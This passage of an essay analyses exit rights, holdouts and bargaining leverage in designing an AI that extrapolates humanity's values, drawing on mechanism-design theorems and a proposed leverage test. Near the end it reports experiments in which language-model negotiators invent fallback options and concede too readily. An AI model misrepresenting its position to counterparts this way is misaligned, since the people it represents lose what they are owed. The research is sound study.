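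Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that giving someone a benefit he didn't ask for doesn't by itself oblige him to repay it. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system, and each spends a day entertaining the others. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thinks you still don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. He adds that a principle of fairness should at least require that your benefit outweigh the burden of doing your share.

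In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had said that people owe a fair share only when an arrangement is just and they have willingly accepted its benefits. But some benefits, such as protection from an asteroid, can't be accepted or refused. If acceptance is necessary, people owe nothing for benefits that others can't withhold from them. The political philosopher George Klosko later argued that people can owe a fair share without having accepted anything, if the benefit is worth the burden of providing it and almost anyone needs it for an acceptable life.

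Klosko's condition seems like the right one for a designer to use. It would cover peace and protection from disasters, but not most moral public goods, such as an end to cruel animal farming, because people can live acceptable lives without them.

An AI that extrapolates values might predict that a person would accept the benefit, and what she must give in return, if she understood them better. This would be good evidence that she benefits, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Nozick's listener could admit that he would have agreed to the broadcasts on reflection and still complain that nobody asked him. The AI also couldn't make the prediction for Ruth, the retired judge, who refuses to let it model her mind.

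The case for requiring a contribution is weakest when someone rejects the project's aim. Suppose the project is to end the killing of animals for food, and one of the ten people is Kofi, the fisherman. Each unit contributed leaves him 0.05 worse off. With the other nine contributing, he has 0.55 if he keeps his unit and −0.5 if he has to give it up. Without the project, he would have 1. He gains nothing from the others' contributions, so even Hart's principle gives them no claim on him. He would still owe a contribution to asteroid protection, which he needs as much as anyone.

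But anyone who wants 3.7 can claim to share Kofi's objection. The members could ask objectors to give the same amount to a different aim, as some countries have asked conscientious objectors to do civilian work instead of military service. If the alternative also gives everyone 0.3 per unit, someone who only pretends to object ends up with 3, the same as if he had contributed to the original aim. Kofi gives up his unit but doesn't have to contribute to something he opposes.

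The members should draw up the list of alternatives in advance. If Kofi could choose freely, he might pay for repairs to his own harbour, which could be worth 0.6 to him and 0.2 to everyone else. A pretender with the same harbour would then have 3.3, so they would be better off pretending.

Even with a good list, an alternative contribution takes a whole unit from a sincere objector, whom the project already harms. When few people are likely to pretend to object, it would be fairer to excuse objectors from that aim without requiring an alternative contribution. Each pretender would leave every other person 0.3 units worse off, but the project would still be worthwhile for contributors if at least four of the ten people contributed.

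## Comparing designs and testing one before it is fixed

A pretender can pass for a sincere objector because nobody else knows what the project is worth to him. Economists have worked out how much a group loses because of this kind of private knowledge when its members can refuse to take part, and that loss may be unavoidable in any design with an exit right.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

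Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows what the object is worth to them but can only estimate what it is worth to the other. A procedure for settling the sale could have four attractive properties:

- It is efficient if the object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer.
- It is honest if neither side can expect to gain by misreporting a value while the other reports truthfully.
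- It is voluntary if neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- It is self-financing if no outsider has to put in money.

They proved that no procedure has all four if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range could occur. This includes haggling. Whatever tactics the two sides would use, a mediator could ask for their values, work out the result those tactics would have produced and impose it. Neither side would then have a reason to lie to the mediator, so a proof about procedures in which both sides are honest also covers all the others.

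Suppose the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. The buyer has no reason to understate his value if the price he pays depends only on the seller's, so he should pay 0.3. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive 0.7. Someone else has to supply the 0.4 difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the gain averages 1/6, counting cases with no trade as 0. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an efficient, honest and voluntary procedure needs a subsidy at least that large.

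Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this case trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One way to achieve this is to have each side name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. Both sides shade their prices, so a seller with a value of 0.5 asks for about 0.58, a buyer with a value of 0.7 offers 0.55, and they miss a deal at 0.6 that would have suited both. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, put the expected gains at 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6.

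Voluntary participation, in this sense, is a simple exit right, and the same loss can occur when L and R divide their ten units. L won't accept less than it could get outside, and R won't concede more than it would lose if L left. If each party knows only its own amount, and each amount could be anywhere from 0 to 4, the best procedure keeps L in only when its staying adds at least 1 unit. With the usual numbers it adds 2, so they agree. If L could get 3.2 outside, its staying would add only 0.8, and they would separate even though both could have done better together.

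A much simpler procedure loses only a little more of the gains. If an outsider fixes the price at 1/2 in advance and the two sides can only accept or refuse, they capture 75% of the gains. Neither side has to guess what the other will do, and neither can gain by lying. Kang and Vondrák prove that when both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average always captures at least half of the gains. Wang (2022) shows in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* that some honest, voluntary and self-financing procedure can guarantee a constant fraction of the gains more generally. These results are encouraging for a designer who wants to publish exit terms and never negotiate them.

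### Many people and one decision

With many people, the loss can become total. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, when each person's stake is private and independent of everyone else's. Under mild conditions, the chance of reaching an efficient yes falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows that yes is the efficient answer.

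Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why. A sensible rule would approve a project if the total gains exceeded the total losses, then tax the gainers and compensate the losers. The gainers would then understate their gains and the losers would exaggerate their losses. Lying could stop a project that the liar wants, but this risk is small in a large group because one person's report hardly affects the decision. Lehrer and Neeman prove that if the rule depends only on what people report, not on who they are, then as the group grows, either the outcome approaches the status quo or the bargaining stops being voluntary.

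They give the example of American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that it was efficient to run each field as a single unit. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not completely under joint management. The European Union has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Miettinen and Vanberg cite the European Commission's 2019 complaint that the unanimity rule had blocked key proposals on growth and taxation for years.

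This is a strong argument against asking all of humanity to consent to a single plan. It is much weaker against exemptions, because nobody has to compensate a person whom the plan leaves alone.

### An AI that already knows everyone's values

Lehrer and Neeman note that if everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, payments that leave everybody better off are not difficult to find when they exist. An AI that could read people's values would seem to be in this position. It would not have to ask Kofi, the fisherman, what the plan is worth to him, so he could not gain by lying.

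Inside the extrapolation, this probably removes most of the problem. But Ruth, the retired judge, refuses to let the AI model her mind, and other people might refuse just to keep their bargaining position secret. A party's outside option also depends on facts that its values don't reveal, such as how far a government has got with a secret AI project. The AI also can't help living people who negotiate before it exists. And knowing that someone would reject every payment the others could offer, as a fanatic might, doesn't produce a deal.

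Perfect knowledge also removes the protection L gets from R's uncertainty. R might offer L 3 units because it isn't sure that L would accept less. An AI working for R could see that L would get 2 by opting out, and offer 2.01. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a milder version, in which a buyer and a seller can trade only through a broker who wants a profit. In the case with values from 0 to 1, the broker does best by allowing a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. A broker who could read both values would allow every worthwhile trade and keep almost all of the gain. An AI that reads values therefore needs a fixed rule for dividing what people gain from cooperating, or the people who control it can take nearly all of that gain.

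### Consent before and after people know the result

The theorem assumes that people can refuse after they learn their own values. The difficulty disappears if they have to commit before then. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention procedures by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that are efficient, give people reason to be honest, and need no outside money. However, someone who already knows his preferences may expect to lose under these procedures.

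We can use Myerson and Satterthwaite's formulas to calculate how many people would then want to leave, if values run from 0 to 1 and the two sides share the burden equally. Before they know their values, the buyer and the seller each expect to gain 1/12, so both would sign. A buyer who then learns that he values the object at less than about 0.41 expects to lose, and so does a seller who values it at more than about 0.59. If they could withdraw at that point, even the best procedure would lose about 16% of the gains in this example.

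Allowing a late exit also changes how much each side gets. Suppose the extrapolation is equally likely to award L 4 units or 1. L expects 2.5, more than the 2 it has outside, so it would sign in advance. If L may also leave afterwards, it can accept a result of 4 and renegotiate a result of 1. R would concede up to 4 to keep L, so L might get 4 either way, leaving R with 6, the same as it could have had without L. The terms could instead raise any award below 2 to 2 and rule out further talks. L would then expect 3 and R would expect 7.

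Early agreement also sometimes depends on mistaken optimism. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who jointly own an AI and disagree about how the world works. He proved that the AI must gradually favor the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes, because under any other policy there would be a change that both parties would welcome, each judging by its own beliefs. If parties L and R start with equal weights, and the AI observes something to which L had given a 90% chance and R a 30% chance, L's weight rises to 0.75 and R's falls to 0.25. Both agreed because each expected the observations to favor it, and R now has good reason to leave. Similarly, a believer and an atheist might both join an extrapolation because each is certain that reflection will prove him right.

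Whether the loser must stay depends partly on what kind of consent he gave. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe a contract as an agreement that people freely join because each expects it to serve them better than their best outside option. Since bringing everyone together to negotiate is rarely practical, they would have AI systems estimate what people would agree to, sometimes by simulating the bargaining. But they consider actual bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definitive agreement, and making a plan for all of humanity is surely such a situation.

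A simulated agreement can be good evidence that a plan is fair, but nobody in it has promised anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to Rawls, arguing that someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday has no duty to sell it at that price on Wednesday if she learned on Tuesday that it was valuable.

Early consent is at least a real promise, though children haven't made one. How firmly it binds a person seems to depend on how much she could foresee and whether she can recover from a bad result. A bondholder who accepts a collective action clause knows roughly what he could lose, but someone who agrees to the combined idealized values of eight billion people doesn't, and she may have to live with them permanently.

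The best compromise is probably to hold people to the exit terms but not to the plan. They would agree in advance what a leaver keeps and still owes, and nobody could reopen those terms after seeing the result. People would lose some of the benefit of committing early, but they could still leave a result they found intolerable, and L could no longer turn an award of 1 into 4.

### Six designs compared

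The figures in the comparison come from the earlier examples and assume that the AI is running and follows its rules. L would have 2 units outside, and can expect 3 from an equal bargain that starts from a quiet exit, or 5 if it can threaten obstruction. Under unanimous consent, ten people share a project worth 10, and the last signer demands everything the others have left. In the free-riding case, ten people have 1 unit each, and one leaves while the rest keep contributing. The sincere objector is Kofi, who has 1 unit if nobody carries out the project to end the killing of animals for food. In both parliaments, the AI applies the Nash rule and nobody may leave.

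| Design | Gain from holding out | Gain from threatening or wanting damage | Gain from free-riding | Cost to Kofi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unanimous consent | 4.5 for the last signer | Up to 1 more for each unit of harm threatened | 0 | 0, because the others must compensate him or give up |
| Free exit with a protected share | Up to 2, or 0 if the exit is severable | 2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
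| Exit with a fallback fixed in advance | 0, or up to 1 if R can reopen the terms | 0 | 0 if leavers still contribute, otherwise 0.7 | 0.45 if excused, 1.15 if he must pay towards another aim |
| Parliament bargaining from the random-dictator point | 0 | A hostile 1% gets 2% of the future, or all of it if it would do enough harm | 0 | Up to 1.5 |
| Parliament with a fixed fallback and a guarantee against harm | 0 | 0 from threats, but resentment can still pay | 0 | Up to 1.5, or less if the guarantee covers his loss |

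A design with no exit does well against every tactic because it ignores all objections, sincere or not. It is acceptable only to someone confident that the AI's result will be good. Small parties can get less than they could have outside, both with no exit and in a parliament that bargains from the random-dictator point.

For exits with a fixed fallback, the last two columns depend on each other. Excusing Kofi from contributing to another aim saves him 0.7 units, but anyone who can imitate him then gains 0.7. No setting of the rule can both spare Kofi this loss and deny his imitators the gain unless the AI can tell them apart.

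The zeros for holding out and damage in that design are also less reliable than they look, because somebody has to choose the fallback. If the rule assumes that L has 2 outside when it has 3.5, it will offer 3 and L will leave, even though both parties would have preferred a deal at 3.7. A fixed price causes the same loss. The designer could revise the fallback when L shows evidence of a better alternative, but L would then have reason to exaggerate its alternatives or spend resources improving them.

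Even with a guarantee against harm, the parliament could still let someone get a larger share through resentment alone, as the fanatic did in the example with the cakes. To prevent this, the AI would also have to ignore most preferences about other people, as Cederborg proposes.

None of the six designs takes away the power of people who can stop the project before it starts. A government that controls the chip supply can demand better terms under any of them, including the design with no exit.

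### A test procedure

A reviewer can check a proposed design for leverage in five steps.

1. List the parties and everything each could do to affect the result, before the AI runs as well as afterwards.
2. For each party and each move, calculate what the party gets with the threat and without it.
3. Repeat the calculation for groups that could act together.
4. Vary every number that is uncertain.
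5. Compare the largest gains with a limit set in advance.

The list should include quiet moves such as delaying, refusing to let the AI model one's mind, or changing one's values. It should also record what each party would never accept. *PieArena* (2026), which tests language models in realistic negotiations, gives such outcomes a payoff of minus infinity. A reviewer should use that value sparingly, because one person who has it under every plan can veto all of them.

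Not all of a party's leverage is a fault in the design, since some of it only brings the party up to what it could have had alone. The reviewer should therefore count only the part above both L's share without the threat and its outside option:

excess leverage = *t* − max(*n*, outside option)

If L would get 2 units by opting out, it has no excess leverage when its share rises from 1 to 2, and 0.5 units of excess leverage when its share rises from 3 to 3.5.

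A design can pass this check for each party alone and still fail when parties can leave together. Suppose that R consists of two groups, M and N, and the plan gives L 3 units and M and N 3.5 each. None of them could make more than 2.5 alone, so none would leave alone. But if L and M could make 7 together, they would gain 0.5 by leaving as a pair, so the plan has to give them at least 7 of the 10 units to keep them. If every pair could make 7, no division would work. The three pairs would need a total of 21 units, but their shares can add up to only 20, because each party belongs to two pairs and the 10 units are counted twice.

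What a group can gain by leaving also depends on how everyone else responds. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studied this for agents in distant parts of the universe that cooperate without communicating, and found that some groups can do better by abandoning the Nash bargaining solution. If each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the others, there is always a division that no group would abandon, provided that groups expect outsiders to respond in the way that is worst for the group while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If each outsider instead does what is best for itself given what the others do, such a division may not exist. The reviewer should record which response the test assumes.

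The reviewer should also check what happens if everyone uses the same tactic at once. A lone free-rider in the group of ten gains only 0.7, but if everyone who can gain by leaving does so, the group shrinks to its stable size of four and the total falls from 30 to 18.

Uncertain numbers matter most at their extremes. When equal parties bargain and can make threats, L's gain from threatening obstruction is half the difference between the harm to R and the loss to L. With the usual figures of 5 and 1, the gain is 2. If the loss to L stays at 1 but the harm to R could be anywhere from 2 to 12, the gain ranges from 0.5 to 5.5, and a test that used only the middle value would give 3. Small changes can also have sudden effects, since a fixed offer of 3 no longer keeps L in once its outside option rises above 3.

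A sensible limit on what a party can gain from a threat depends on how much it must give up to prepare that threat. If L would have to give up 0.6 units to become able to obstruct, and the design never lets it gain more than 0.5, then L has no reason to prepare. When anyone can make a threat without giving anything up, such as by pretending to object, the limit has to be close to zero.

### What experiments with language models can add

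A reviewer could also let software agents bargain under the proposed rules and see what they find. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 had language models negotiate, though none involved idealized values or compared exit rules.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the study most directly relevant to exit, varied the fallbacks. In it, four small OpenAI models each negotiated the sale of a house to a copy of itself. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In the basic version, with 100 negotiations per model, the median price was between $225,000 and $228,500 when the models bargained in ordinary language. Human pairs had settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the limits.

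The researchers then created six scenarios in which one or both sides had a strong fallback and little time pressure, or a weak fallback and a lot of time pressure. These differences should have changed the price, but mostly they had no effect or moved it in the wrong direction. When the models had details about the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. With o4-mini, the median price was $226,300 when the seller was strong and $235,000 when the seller was weak. In the basic version, o4-mini also invented a fallback in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

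Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested four small models from 2024 and 2025, which is weak evidence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) suggests the opposite. It had models of differing capability negotiate supply contracts with one another, each holding private information, and compared the results with a benchmark for rational bargainers. More capable models realized more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. An exit right would be useless to a person whose agent accepts such contracts.

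Knowing the other side's values doesn't seem to be enough to negotiate well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) gave agents information about their counterparts' preferences. The agents understood them early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the parties' preferences did. Making the agents state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the agreements more efficient.

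How the models generally bargain also affects the results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) put 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive offers, many of which the others rejected. People and language models did about equally well overall, but people aimed for fair exchanges while the models made concessions to win acceptance. The paper warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation. In role-play negotiations with fallbacks, however, Akçakır found that models without an explicit instruction to cooperate had success rates 50–80% lower than models with one. A delegate's apparent bargaining style may therefore depend heavily on how its instructions are worded.

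These experiments suggest that a design could pass a test with language models only because the models failed to notice their leverage. The designer learns something useful if an agent finds a way to exploit the terms, but if it finds none, a more capable agent still might. *TERMS Bench* adds that when two language models negotiate, the result depends on both one agent's skill and the other's unpredictable behaviour, so the cause is hard to identify.

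A better experiment would have one agent play L against a scripted R, and would vary only the exit terms while keeping time pressure the same. In theory, L should get 2 units when R can fully replace it, 3 when L can only leave quietly, and 5 when L can threaten to obstruct. If L gets about 3.5 each time, the agent is ignoring its fallback, and the designer can't yet use the experiment to judge whether the exit terms are safe.
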